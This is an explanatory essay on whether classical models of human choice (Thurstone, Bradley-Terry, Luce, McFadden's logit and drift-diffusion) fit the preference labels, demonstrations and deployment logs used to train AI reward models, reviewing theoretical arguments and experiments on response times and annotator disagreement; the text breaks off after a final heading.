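# Do laboratory-tested models of human choice fit real AI feedback data?

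## Choice models and the kinds of AI feedback they are applied to

A choice model is a formula that gives the probability of choosing each available option. Psychologists, statisticians and economists developed the standard models between the 1920s and the 1970s to describe how people judge which of two weights is heavier or which roast tastes better, and how they choose between driving and taking the bus to work. AI developers now use the same formulas to turn people's judgments of AI behaviour into training signals and rankings.

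The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made the release of ChatGPT possible. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they ask annotators, people paid or recruited to judge AI outputs, which output is better, and use the recorded answers, called preference labels, to train a reward model, a second model that scores each output. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model, and it mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

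In the second step, a developer uses the choice model to go from "this person picked answer A" to "answer A deserves a score 1.3 points higher". If the model describes the annotators badly, the error carries over into the scores.

### From lifted weights to the logit

People contradict themselves. Ask someone twice which of two cylinders is heavier and the answers may differ. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, explained this by supposing that each object produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person reports whichever impression happens to be stronger at that moment. The law in its full form lets every object fluctuate by a different amount and lets the two impressions rise and fall together. That can leave more unknowns than equations, so Thurstone set out five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. The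 simplest, Case V, gives every object the same bell-shaped spread of impressions. If s(A) is the typical value of A, then

P(A over B) = Φ( (s(A) − s(B)) / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the spread of the difference between the two impressions. This is a random utility model: each option has a fixed value plus random noise, and the person picks the highest total.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a different formula in 1952, with food tasting in mind. Each option has a positive worth w, and

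P(A over B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)).

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits Ernst Zermelo with first proposing the Bradley–Terry model, in 1929, for chess players. Writing each item's worth as the exponential of a score, w(A) = exp(s(A)), gives the version that AI developers use, in which the log-odds that A beats B equal s(A) − s(B). The probability that A wins is then an S-shaped function of the score difference, very close to the curve in Thurstone's model. Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results in practice, citing a comparison on test data about typewriter carbon paper.

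Both formulas deal with pairs. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce took up menus of any size, a menu being the set of options a person sees when choosing. Luce's choice axiom, also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the claim that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. It follows that every option has a worth and that

P(A from the menu) = w(A) / (sum of w over the whole menu).

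Suppose A, B and C have worths 6, 3 and 1. When only A and B are available, A is chosen two times in three. Adding C lowers A's probability to 60% and B's to 30%, so the odds between them are still two to one. With two options, Luce's formula is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. Luce's axiom is a strong claim, and economists have known since 1960 that it fails when two of the options are nearly identical.

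Daniel McFadden, an economist, reached the same formula in 1974 from another direction. McFadden started with people who always choose what is best for them, and put the randomness in what the researcher cannot see about their tastes and circumstances. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awards the economics prize that McFadden shared in 2000, gives the derivation in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000). Utility is a visible part v plus a hidden part. If the hidden parts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve also called the double exponential, then

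P(A from the menu) = exp(β v(A)) / (sum of exp(β v) over the whole menu).

This is the multinomial logit. The constant β is inversely proportional to the spread of the hidden part. As β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1, and at β = 0 all options are equally likely. Setting w = exp(βv) turns the logit into Luce's rule, and Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, treat the two as the same model. With two options, dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(β v(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β(v(A) − v(B)))), which is Bradley-Terry again with scores βv.

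Researchers in AI and robotics apply the formula to actions too. Boltzmann rationality is the assumption that people choose an option or action with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward times a constant:

P(action a) = exp(β R(a)) / (sum of exp(β R) over all available actions).

The name comes from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used an expression of the same form for the states of a gas. Under this model, a driver choosing between two routes whose rewards differ by one point takes the better route 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. Only the product of β and R affects these probabilities, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves them unchanged. A researcher therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether the driver is a careless person with strong preferences or a careful person with weak ones.

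### The product rule

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another are the difference between their scores. These differences add, so the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm cite this product rule as the classical characterization of Luce's model for binary choice, so data that violate it cannot come from any set of Bradley-Terry scores.

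Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Each result has odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33 to one. Under Bradley-Terry, these odds multiply to give 5.44 to one for A over C, a probability of 84.5%. If A actually beats C 75% or 95% of the time, no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce all three figures. Thurstone's Case V predicts 85.3%, which few experiments could distinguish from 84.5%. When preferences are stronger, the two models differ more in relative terms on how often A loses to C. From two 90% results, Bradley-Terry predicts that A loses 1.2% of the time, and Thurstone predicts 0.5%.

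Bradley analyzes real data from a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 comparisons in all. Version 2 beat version 3 in 46 of 63 comparisons, and version 3 beat version 1 in 39 of 54. By the product rule, version 2 should then beat version 1 about 88% of the time. It did so in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%. This is within the range of about 76% to 94% that the rule predicts once sampling error in the two smaller sets of comparisons is included. Bradley's formal test of fit, which uses all the pairs, also gives no reason to doubt the model. Because sampling error can make the predicted range this wide, passing a check of the product rule means little unless the check uses a lot of data.

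The same taste test shows why people want the rule to hold. Nobody compared versions 3 and 4 with each other, but the model still predicts that version 3 would win about 62% of the time, because both were compared with versions 1 and 2. The model also needs only three free parameters to determine the six pairwise probabilities among four options. For a hundred chatbots, 99 parameters determine all 4,950 pairwise probabilities.

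### Fitting a reward model

Bradley and Terry estimated the products' worths by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed choices most probable. For a complete table of products, these values make each product's predicted total of wins equal its actual total. In the taste test those totals were 66, 205, 56 and 45. Apart from how often each pair met, the fitting uses only these totals. If product A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, and each pair meets equally often, then all three have the same number of wins and the fitted model puts every contest at 50%. The scores look orderly, and only a separate test of fit would reveal the circular pattern.

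Fitting a reward model works the same way, except that a neural network replaces the table of worths. The network takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score r. This setup makes the first assumption, that an answer to a given prompt has one score, whatever answer the annotator saw beside it.

Next the developer converts the gap between two options' scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry curve, P = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)). This holds decisiveness constant, meaning how steeply the odds of winning rise with the gap. A gap of 0.85 always means a 70% chance of winning, whether the prompt is a question about medication or a request for a limerick.

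The developer then multiplies the probabilities of all the labels together, or in practice sums their logarithms, and adjusts the network to make the total as large as possible. Multiplying is valid only if the labels are independent, so that a tired annotator's last answer doesn't affect the next. Bradley states this assumption explicitly, along with a ban on ties. If the network already scores A two points above B, it gives A an 88% chance of winning. A label for A then changes the scores in proportion to 0.12, and a label for B in proportion to 0.88. The unexpected label therefore has more than seven times the effect, even if the annotator clicked it by mistake.

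The remaining assumption, which is easy to overlook, is that labels from different annotators can be pooled. Developers make this assumption unless they add something to tell annotators apart. In an example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets, each comparing every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. When their choices are pooled, the three diets look much alike and the standard test finds no clear difference between them, but separate analysis shows that the judges disagree strongly. A reward model trained on the pooled labels would give the diets similar scores, which would not match either judge's preferences.

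A reward model may predict poorly on new prompts even if the choice model is exactly right, because the network may generalize badly. None of these assumptions concerns that source of error.

### Three kinds of feedback

Pairwise comparisons are the kind of feedback closest to the original experiments. A second kind is demonstrations, in which a person writes the answer or performs the task. The third is deployment logs, which are records of user activity in a released AI product, such as ratings, retries, edits and follow-up messages. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists many finer types, including rankings, corrections and "implicit feedback", but these three are enough to show how much the data the formulas are now applied to can differ from the original experiments.

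Choice models began in very controlled settings. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone describes the ideal case for his law of comparative judgment as one observer making several hundred judgments on every pair in a series of weights, grey papers or line lengths. The table compares that case with typical AI feedback.

| | Laboratory comparison | Pairwise AI comparison | Demonstration | Deployment log |
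|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Objects that differ in one attribute | Long texts that differ in accuracy, length, tone and much else | A task to carry out | An answer to the user's own request |
| Stakes | Little beyond the session | Usually pay for the work, whichever answer wins | Effort and skill, sometimes physical risk | The user's own task, though a rating earns nothing |
| Menu | Two objects | Two or a few outputs that the developer picked | Everything the person could have done | Usually one answer, to rate or ignore |
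| Repetition | Hundreds of judgments per pair | Often one label per pair | Few attempts per task | Rarely the same conversation twice |

For pairwise comparisons, the most serious difference between laboratory tests and AI feedback is probably the stimulus. Bradley, after long experience with food and consumer tests, found that the model usually fits well, and that when it fails, one of the products often has a characteristic that the others lack. Two chatbot answers often differ in this way, for example when only one contains a table, a refusal or an invented reference, whereas four recipes for the same product seldom do. Thurstone was already cautious in 1927 about moving from weights to handwriting and from one observer to a group, writing that the step was safe provided the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements".

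The lack of repetition makes the model harder to test. Bradley could test it because each pair in his test had been judged dozens of times. When each pair of answers has only one label, there is no observed percentage to compare with the predicted one. Leaderboards that rank whole chatbots are better suited to this test because they compare the same two systems many times on different prompts.

Demonstrations require a choice model only when somebody uses them to infer what the person wanted. A developer who trains a language model to imitate well-written answers needs no theory of why the writers chose their words. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, does need one, and Boltzmann rationality is the usual candidate. One problem is that the model's denominator covers everything the person might have done. Ten successive moves with four options each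 already make more than a million paths, which is more than anyone considers. Kaufmann and colleagues add that demonstrations do not in general determine a unique reward, that they require someone who can do the task well, that a system learning from them struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not act the way they would want a machine to act.

Deployment logs are the furthest from laboratory conditions. A user who clicks thumbs-down has compared the answer with something, perhaps with what they hoped for or with yesterday's answer, but the log does not record what. To fit a pairwise model, the developer has to assume what the other option was, for example by treating a regenerated answer that the user kept as the winner over the one before it. Logs also contain ratings only for answers that users chose to rate, so a choice model fitted to them describes those users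 on those occasions. James Heckman worked on the same kind of gap in labour statistics, where wages are observed only for people who chose to work.

### What could carry over

A claim that a choice model "works" for AI feedback may mean that the model's form also applies to that feedback. In this form, each option has one score, and the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the gap between their scores. Reward-model training requires only that the form apply, because the developer estimates all the scores from the new labels.

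A bolder claim is that the fitted numbers carry over to new settings. Before the Bay Area Rapid Transit trains opened around San Francisco, McFadden forecast their ridership using a model tested on the trips people were already making. Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden* gives his forecast as 6.3%, against an official forecast of 15%. The AI counterpart is borrowing a value of β from another task, for example by assuming that annotators are as decisive about legal advice as they were about jokes. The borrowed value can be badly wrong even if the model's form is right. But anyone who infers rewards from demonstrations has to make some such assumption, because only the product of β and reward can be inferred from behaviour.

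The third candidate is the mental process, but the formula's success proves little about it. Thurstone and Luce took choice itself to be random, while McFadden took it to be fixed but only partly visible to the researcher. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) points out that one person whose tastes vary from occasion to occasion is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but differing tastes. Suppose 70% of labels favour answer A. Every annotator might waver, choosing A 70% of the time, or 70% of annotators might firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. The reward model would be the same either way. But if the developer put the same question to the same people again, the wavering annotators would repeat their earlier answer 58% of the time, and the firm ones would always repeat it.

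Even for judges who waver, pairwise choices reveal little about the kind of noise involved. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977) proves that several noise distributions in Thurstone's model give exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities for pairs, so collecting more pairwise labels will not show which distribution is right. The double exponential becomes the only possibility when judges choose among three options at a time.

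How much it matters whether a choice model describes people's mental processes correctly depends on what the model is for. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, which uses models to understand the world, with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning, which uses them to act in it. A developer who only wants a usable score need not worry much about how annotators make their choices until the interface changes or a new group of annotators takes over. Whether the old scores still hold then depends on that process.

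Researchers and developers can take one of three views of this evidence. The first is that the Bradley-Terry form is accurate enough for scoring and ranking AI outputs, however annotators actually decide. The second is that psychology and econometrics have already found where that form fails, and that AI developers should adopt the richer models those fields developed in response. The third is that many labels record an answer put together on the spot rather than a settled preference, and that no choice model can recover what people value from them.

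## The case that the simple model is good enough

Defenders of the Bradley-Terry model argue that developers train a reward model to choose between answers, so its scores only have to rank better answers above worse ones and give the next stage of training a usable signal. On this view, evidence that real choices depart from Bradley-Terry shows something about people but is not yet a reason for developers to change the formula.

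### Getting the order right

The clearest argument for this view comes from Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Suppose every answer has a true score r, which nobody observes, and the reward model gives it an estimated score r̂. The estimates are order-consistent if, for any two answers with different true scores,

(r̂(A) − r̂(B)) × (r(A) − r(B)) > 0.

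The product is positive only when both differences have the same sign, so the condition means that the estimates rank every pair of answers in the same order as the true scores. For example, estimates of 1, 2 and 50 satisfy it when the true scores are 1, 2 and 3. A developer who generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a technique called best-of-N sampling, would pick the same answer using either set of scores.

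The developer can check the estimates only against labels, and labels contain mistakes. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators pick the truly better answer at least half the time, and more often as the true gap in quality widens. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model both satisfy this assumption, as does any other curve that rises with the gap. Under this assumption, the best prediction of each label is the truly better answer, so a model that predicts labels as well as possible must rank the answers correctly.

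Sun and colleagues' formal guarantee is much narrower than this intuition. It ensures that 80% of pairs come out in the right order only if annotators are right more than 97% of the time on most pairs, but they treat error rates of 5% to 38% as realistic.

Bradley-Terry suits the goal of ranking options because it gives A more than a 50% chance of beating B exactly when A has the higher score. The ranking can be right even if the model uses the wrong curve to turn score differences into probabilities. When every pair meets equally often, the fitted model ranks options by their total wins, and an option with a higher true score has a better chance against every opponent, whatever the curve's exact shape. If some options meet stronger opponents than others do, the model relies on the curve to correct for the difference, so a wrong curve can misplace an option.

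But total wins mean little when an answer appears in only one comparison, as is usual in reward-model data. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks whole chatbots by users' votes. Arena had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, an average of more than 26,000 per chatbot, so a stable ranking is realistic there. A reward model can score answers from so few comparisons only because the network gives similar scores to similar answers.

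An ordinary classifier can learn the order too. The developer splits each pair, marks one answer "won" and the other "lost", and trains the classifier to predict the mark from the prompt and one answer. The log-odds of "won" serve as the score. If the classifier marks both answers correctly, it also orders the pair correctly, so the share of misordered pairs is at most the sum of its error rates on winning and losing answers. The method works because a better answer wins more often against a randomly drawn opponent. But its scores are not Bradley-Terry scores, and the gaps between answers' scores can differ from those in the Bradley-Terry model.

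Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 training runs. They generated answers with six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, plus a fine-tuned version of each), mainly on two Anthropic datasets with about 42,000 training prompts each. They used an existing reward model in place of human annotators and deliberately added errors to its choices, more often when two answers had similar scores. They then used each newly trained reward model to pick the best of 500 answers to each test prompt, and scored the picks with the existing reward model.

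The classifiers generally picked better answers. With 40,000 labels, Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers held up better as errors became more common. At one fixed noise level, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels.

The simulated errors followed a logistic curve, which is the Bradley-Terry model. So even where Bradley-Terry describes the labels exactly, another method may choose better answers. This supports judging a training method by its results rather than its realism. The experiments can't show that human labels come from a fixed set of scores, because the simulation supplied those scores.

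The same problem affects another of their findings. The order argument doesn't require both answers to respond to the same prompt, and comparing answers to different prompts produced better reward models, especially when answers to the same prompt were about equally good. But the simulated annotator used one scale for all prompts, and a person may not have a single scale for comparing a limerick with advice about medication.

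### When annotators disagree

The argument so far assumes that the answers have one true order. When annotators disagree, the developer has to decide whose order the scores should follow, and the majority's is a natural choice. One test of a method comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. If a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, that answer is the Condorcet winner, and a good method should rank it first.

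Bradley-Terry fitting can fail this test. Suppose three of five annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner, since three of the five prefer it to both B and C. If all five label every pair, A wins 6 of its 10 comparisons, while B wins 7 of its 10 because it gets two votes against A and all five against C. The fitted model ranks answers by total wins, so it puts B first.

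Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF works well despite this failure because of how developers collect labels. They assume that annotators compare every pair of answers to a prompt and that exactly one annotator labels each pair, so every pair's result is 100% to 0%. A Condorcet winner among n answers wins all n − 1 of its comparisons, while every other answer loses at least one, so ranking by total wins puts the winner first. If the labels fit a single ranking, the best answer has n − 1 wins, the next has n − 2 and so on, and the fitted model recovers the whole ranking.

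One annotator per pair is a realistic assumption, since a second label for each pair would double the cost. Labels for every pair are realistic in some projects. OpenAI, for example, has had annotators rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Some public datasets have only two answers per prompt, and for those the theorem guarantees only that the answer that won the single comparison gets the higher score.

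The more serious weakness is that the "majority" on each pair is one person. Suppose the developer sends each of the three pairs in the example to one of the five annotators at random. A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, and B wins both of its own 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a circle and all three answers tie. The theorem holds for the labels in every case, yet A, the answer that most annotators prefer, comes first less often than B. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", a product of cost constraints.

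They propose that developers who can afford several labels per pair take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. In the example, this puts A first, but it also makes a 51–49 vote count as much as a unanimous one.

### Two general justifications of the logit

Two results from economics also suggest that the logit, and Bradley-Terry with it, applies more widely than its original assumptions imply.

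Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive it from the cost of paying attention. A person has prior beliefs about some options but doesn't know what each is really worth. Before choosing, the person can investigate in any way they like, at a cost of λ for each unit by which they reduce their uncertainty. The unit is based on entropy, and the cost is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions the person has to ask. The person chooses the investigation with the best expected payoff after costs. It never pays to distinguish between two findings that lead to the same choice, so the problem comes down to how often to pick each option in each possible situation. The solution is

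P(A from the menu) = p(A) exp(v(A)/λ) / (sum of p exp(v/λ) over the whole menu)

where v is an option's true payoff and p is how often the person picks it on average across all the situations they considered possible.

If the options look alike beforehand, the p's are equal and cancel, which leaves the ordinary logit with β = 1/λ, without assuming Gumbel noise. This could describe annotation quite well. An annotator who stops reading two long answers once further checking isn't worth the effort may produce Bradley-Terry labels.

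But two chatbot answers seldom look alike, even at a glance. If an annotator picks the longer answer 70% of the time on average, p adds 0.85 to the longer answer's log-odds of being chosen, even when both answers are equally good. A reward model trained on those labels will score longer answers higher. The derivation also depends on measuring the cost of attention by entropy, as Matějka and McKay acknowledge.

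Their model also sometimes violates Luce's axiom when the menu changes. In one of their examples, someone takes a safe option without looking into a doubtful one. Adding a third option with large possible gains and losses makes investigating worthwhile, and the person sometimes finds that the doubtful option is best. The addition therefore raises the probability of choosing the doubtful option from zero, which cannot happen in any random utility model.

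In *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, McFadden and Train (2000) study a richer model, the mixed logit. It assumes that each person follows an ordinary logit but that tastes differ, and it averages the choice probabilities over the population. They prove that, under mild conditions such as continuously varying utilities and no exact ties, a mixed logit can approximate any given random utility model as closely as one likes. The proof approximates the true utilities with polynomials whose coefficients vary at random, then adds Gumbel noise small enough to change very few choices. McFadden and Train note that other noise distributions would also work, though most are harder to compute with, so the theorem gives no reason to think the logistic curve in particular is true.

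A single logit may not fit labels pooled from different annotators, because an average of different logits is usually not a logit. Suppose half the annotators read carefully. They prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, so by the product rule they prefer A to C 98.8% of the time. The other half click at random. The pooled labels then favour A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 74%, where a single Bradley-Terry model predicts 84.5% for A over C. The pooled data violate the product rule even though every annotator obeys it. Defenders of the simple model would reply that the pooled data still rank the options A, B, C, which is true in this case.

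McFadden and Train's theorem does not specify which mixture a developer should use, or guarantee that the data can identify it. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026), a paper that Chang, Narita and Saito first circulated in 2022, gives an exact condition for matching any random utility model across all menus drawn from a fixed list of options. In most cases, the number of measured characteristics must be at least the number of options minus one. With four DVDs and two characteristics, a standard mixed logit could not closely match half of the possible preference rankings. Chatbot answers should meet the condition easily, because a language model represents each text with a thousand or more numbers. The harder problem is that, with only one label per pair, a developer cannot tell whether annotators disagree with one another or whether the same annotator would answer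 differently if asked again.

### What a score gap measures

Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning raises their average, so it also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a cautious style always produces answers that score 2, while a bold style produces answers that score 0 half the time and 3 half the time. The cautious style has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. If the reward model stretches the top score from 3 to 5, the order is unchanged, but the bold style now has the higher average, 2.5. A reward model that ranks answers correctly can therefore still lead reinforcement learning to favor the wrong style, though how much harm this does in practice is an empirical question.

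Sun and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry network recovers the true score gaps if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and there are enough comparisons. Under that model, a 99% preference implies a gap 5.4 times as large as a 70% preference does, compared with 4.4 times under Thurstone's Case V. Large gaps are also hard to measure even with the right curve, because a small error in the estimated probability shifts the estimated gap about 25 times as much at 99% as at 50%.

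The case most favourable to Xiao and colleagues' theorem is the one where single labels fit one ranking perfectly. In that case, the labels put no upper limit on the gaps, because widening them always makes the observed labels more probable. The size of the gaps therefore depends on the network and on when training stops.

Even a correctly estimated gap measures how consistently annotators prefer one answer to another, not how much they care. If 99% of annotators slightly prefer the answer without a typo, the gap is 4.6. If only 60% prefer the answer that warns of a dangerous drug interaction, because the rest missed the warning, the gap is 0.4. In Matějka and McKay's model, doubling the effort that attention requires halves the gap that a given difference in quality produces.

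Xiao and colleagues go further and argue that a ranking is the wrong target for a system that writes text. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, a language model that always gives the first never gives the answer the minority prefers. They want the model to give the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%. They prove that, with more than two answers, one set of probabilities can match all the pairwise percentages only if those percentages fit Bradley-Terry exactly. A developer with this goal therefore has to check whether Bradley-Terry describes the annotators, which the order argument was meant to make unnecessary.

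## The case for richer models from psychology and econometrics

When psychologists and economists found that people departed from the logit model, they tried to model the departures. They developed nested logits for menus with near-duplicates and limited-attention models for shoppers who overlook some products. On the second view of AI feedback, annotators depart from Bradley-Terry in similar ways, and developers throw away information by recording only which answer won. Annotators also take varying amounts of time to decide, may judge an answer against an expectation, and may know that the AI could have done better. Existing theories have formulas for all of this, and researchers have turned several of them into training methods.

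### Response times and drift-diffusion

The drift-diffusion model, which goes back to work on memory by the psychologist Roger Ratcliff in 1978, treats a decision as a build-up of noisy evidence. The evidence starts at zero, and after τ seconds it stands at

E(τ) = vτ + W(τ)

where v is a steady drift and W(τ) is random noise with mean zero and variance τ. The person picks A if the evidence reaches an upper boundary at +a first, and B if it reaches a lower boundary at −a first. In models of preference, v is the difference in value between A and B, and a measures the person's caution. Two formulas follow:

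P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. When the options are equally good, the mean decision time is a². The first formula is Bradley-Terry with a score gap of 2av, so anyone who accepts the drift-diffusion model can still use Bradley-Terry for the choices. The drift-diffusion model also predicts decision times, and those predictions can be wrong even where Bradley-Terry describes the choices correctly.

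If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the mean choice is tanh(av). Dividing it by the mean decision time gives

mean choice / mean decision time = v/a.

The evidence always ends at +a or −a, so its average end point is a times the mean choice. The noise averages out to zero, so the average end point is also v times the mean decision time. Setting the two equal shows that the ratio of mean choice to mean decision time is v/a, which is proportional to the value gap.

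Response times add the most information when one option wins almost every time. With a = 1, a gap of 2 means A wins 98.2% of the time, in an average of 0.48 seconds, and a gap of 4 means A wins 99.97% of the time, in 0.25 seconds. A developer with a hundred labels could hardly tell 98 wins from 100, but would notice that the decision time had almost halved. Response times can also separate caution (a) from strength of preference (v), which choices alone cannot do. A person with a = 1 and v = 2 chooses A exactly as often as one with a = 2 and v = 1, but the second person takes four times as long.

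Most of the evidence that this works in practice comes from simulated response times. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the ratio to find a person's favourite option within a fixed amount of that person's time. A method that uses only choices learns most from close pairs, which are also the pairs people take longest over. The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person in three laboratory datasets of real choices and times, then used the fitted models to simulate new choices and times. In one dataset, 42 people chose between food gambles, and in another, 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with a reference snack ten times. Adding response times consistently reduced errors in finding the favourite. Because the simulated people were built to follow the drift-diffusion model, the result shows how much response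 times would help if real people followed it too.

The ratio needs an average time for each pair, and a reward-model dataset often has only one label per pair. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, deal with this by first making a rough estimate r₀ of the reward gap and an estimate t of the mean decision time. With a = 1, they then choose the final reward gap r to minimize the average of

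(Y − T·r₀ − t·(r − r₀))²

where Y is the observed choice and T the observed time. If r₀ is exactly right, Y − T·r₀ averages zero, because the mean choice equals the true gap times the mean time. The best r is then r₀ itself, however wrong t may be. If t is exactly right instead, the correction r − r₀ removes the whole error in r₀. When both are off, the error that remains is roughly the product of the two, so a first estimate 20% too high and a time estimate 10% too high leave an error of about 2%.

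Sawarni and colleagues tested the method only on simulated response times. Even in their most realistic test, on AI-generated images from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, they used an existing scoring model to simulate both the choices and the response times. Their method recovered the scores more accurately than training on choices alone. They note that drift-diffusion models often treat the time a person needs just to take in the options as constant for images, but that this time may depend on the text in language tasks.

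### Mixed groups of annotators

Response times might also help with pooled labels from people who disagree. Suppose half the annotators strongly prefer A, with v = 4, half mildly prefer B, with v = −1, and everyone has a = 1. A wins 56% of the labels. Fitting Bradley-Terry to these labels would give a value gap of about 0.12, but the average gap is 1.5. The simple ratio gives 0.24, which is only slightly better, because people with weaker preferences take longer and dominate the average time.

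*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover the average gap even if each annotator supplies a single anonymous label. The method multiplies each choice, coded +1 or −1, by a weight that is large for quick decisions and small for slow ones. The paper proves that exactly one smooth weighting gives an average equal to v for every possible v, so the same weighting is also right for any mixture of people. The weighting depends on the boundary, which the method estimates mainly from the fastest responses, because the drift has had little time to act in those and the response time depends mostly on how far away the boundary is.

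They also tested the method on real response times from a laboratory task in which 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller amount of money today and a larger amount later. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person, with one weight for the amount and one for the delay, and averaged the results to get a target. They then tried to recover the direction of that target from a few thousand anonymous choices. Using response times brought the estimate to within about 4 degrees of the target direction, while a pooled Bradley-Terry model stayed 6 to 7 degrees away. The improvement is small, and the task is much simpler than reading two essays.

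The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, but when Li and colleagues fitted the 42 participants in the food-gamble data separately, the boundaries ranged from 0.7 to 2.5. Some of that spread is probably estimation error, but if the estimates are accurate, the most cautious person would take about twelve times as long as the least cautious to choose between equally good options. The method would treat the least cautious person's quick choices as strong preferences. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators and suggest adjustments.

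Response times may also help a model adapt to a new person without retraining. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that predicts someone's next choice from examples of their earlier ones. They prove that its predictions can stay biased however many examples it receives, and that adding response times removes the bias. The proof covers only a one-layer network that decodes the choices with a fixed linear map, so it does not establish their broader claim that adaptation from choices alone is fundamentally impossible. Under the Bradley-Terry model they assume, enough choices between varied pairs would determine the person's preferences, so a network with a more flexible decoder could in principle recover them.

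### Response times from people reading AI text

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant test. Instead of relying on the full drift-diffusion model, the method assumes only that, among similar comparisons by the same annotator, a faster choice tends to mean a stronger preference. It sorts each group of such comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger score gaps. If a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces exactly to Bradley-Terry. With simulated response times, it matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy using 61% to 83% as much data.

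They then applied it to real annotation times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 annotators compared about 10,000 pairs of AI answers, with four annotators per pair. They trained each reward model on one randomly chosen label per pair, tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

| Information added to the labels | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
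| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random order in place of strength | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Annotator's own report of a slight or clear preference | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Response times did no better than random numbers, and using them lowered accuracy by more than five points compared with ignoring them. On new pairs from MultiPref itself, the time-based model did slightly better than the Bradley-Terry baseline, 72.4% against 70.9%, but it did almost as well with the times in random order, at 72.2%. Stopping Bradley-Terry training one pass earlier raised the baseline's accuracy to 74.2%.

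The appendices help explain why. Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among annotators as a stand-in for the strength of a preference. Its correlation with response time was only −0.05 overall and −0.08 within the typical annotator. Response time correlated much more strongly with text length, at 0.47. When they compared only texts of similar length, the correlation between response time and agreement was again −0.05.

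This is not a fair test of drift-diffusion, because the recorded time covers much more than the choice. MultiPref's annotators also rated helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, stated how strong their preference was, and gave reasons. A clear preference with a long justification could therefore take longer than a close decision with a short one. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest trying simpler tasks, in which annotators only pick an answer. Even then, annotators would probably spend most of the time reading. Someone comparing snacks can recall what both taste like within a second, whereas an annotator may not find the decisive error until the last paragraph of the second answer, and one who labels quickly may have skipped that paragraph.

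The gain from using agreement is better evidence for the general idea that labels alone omit useful information about how strong a preference is. With the agreement figures, the reward model matched Bradley-Terry's final benchmark score using about 30% fewer pairs, though the developer had to pay for four labels on each pair. Feeding the same figures into the Bradley-Terry loss as probabilities raised the score by only half a point, which was within the noise, so the gain also depended on how the method used them.

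### Prospect theory as a training loss

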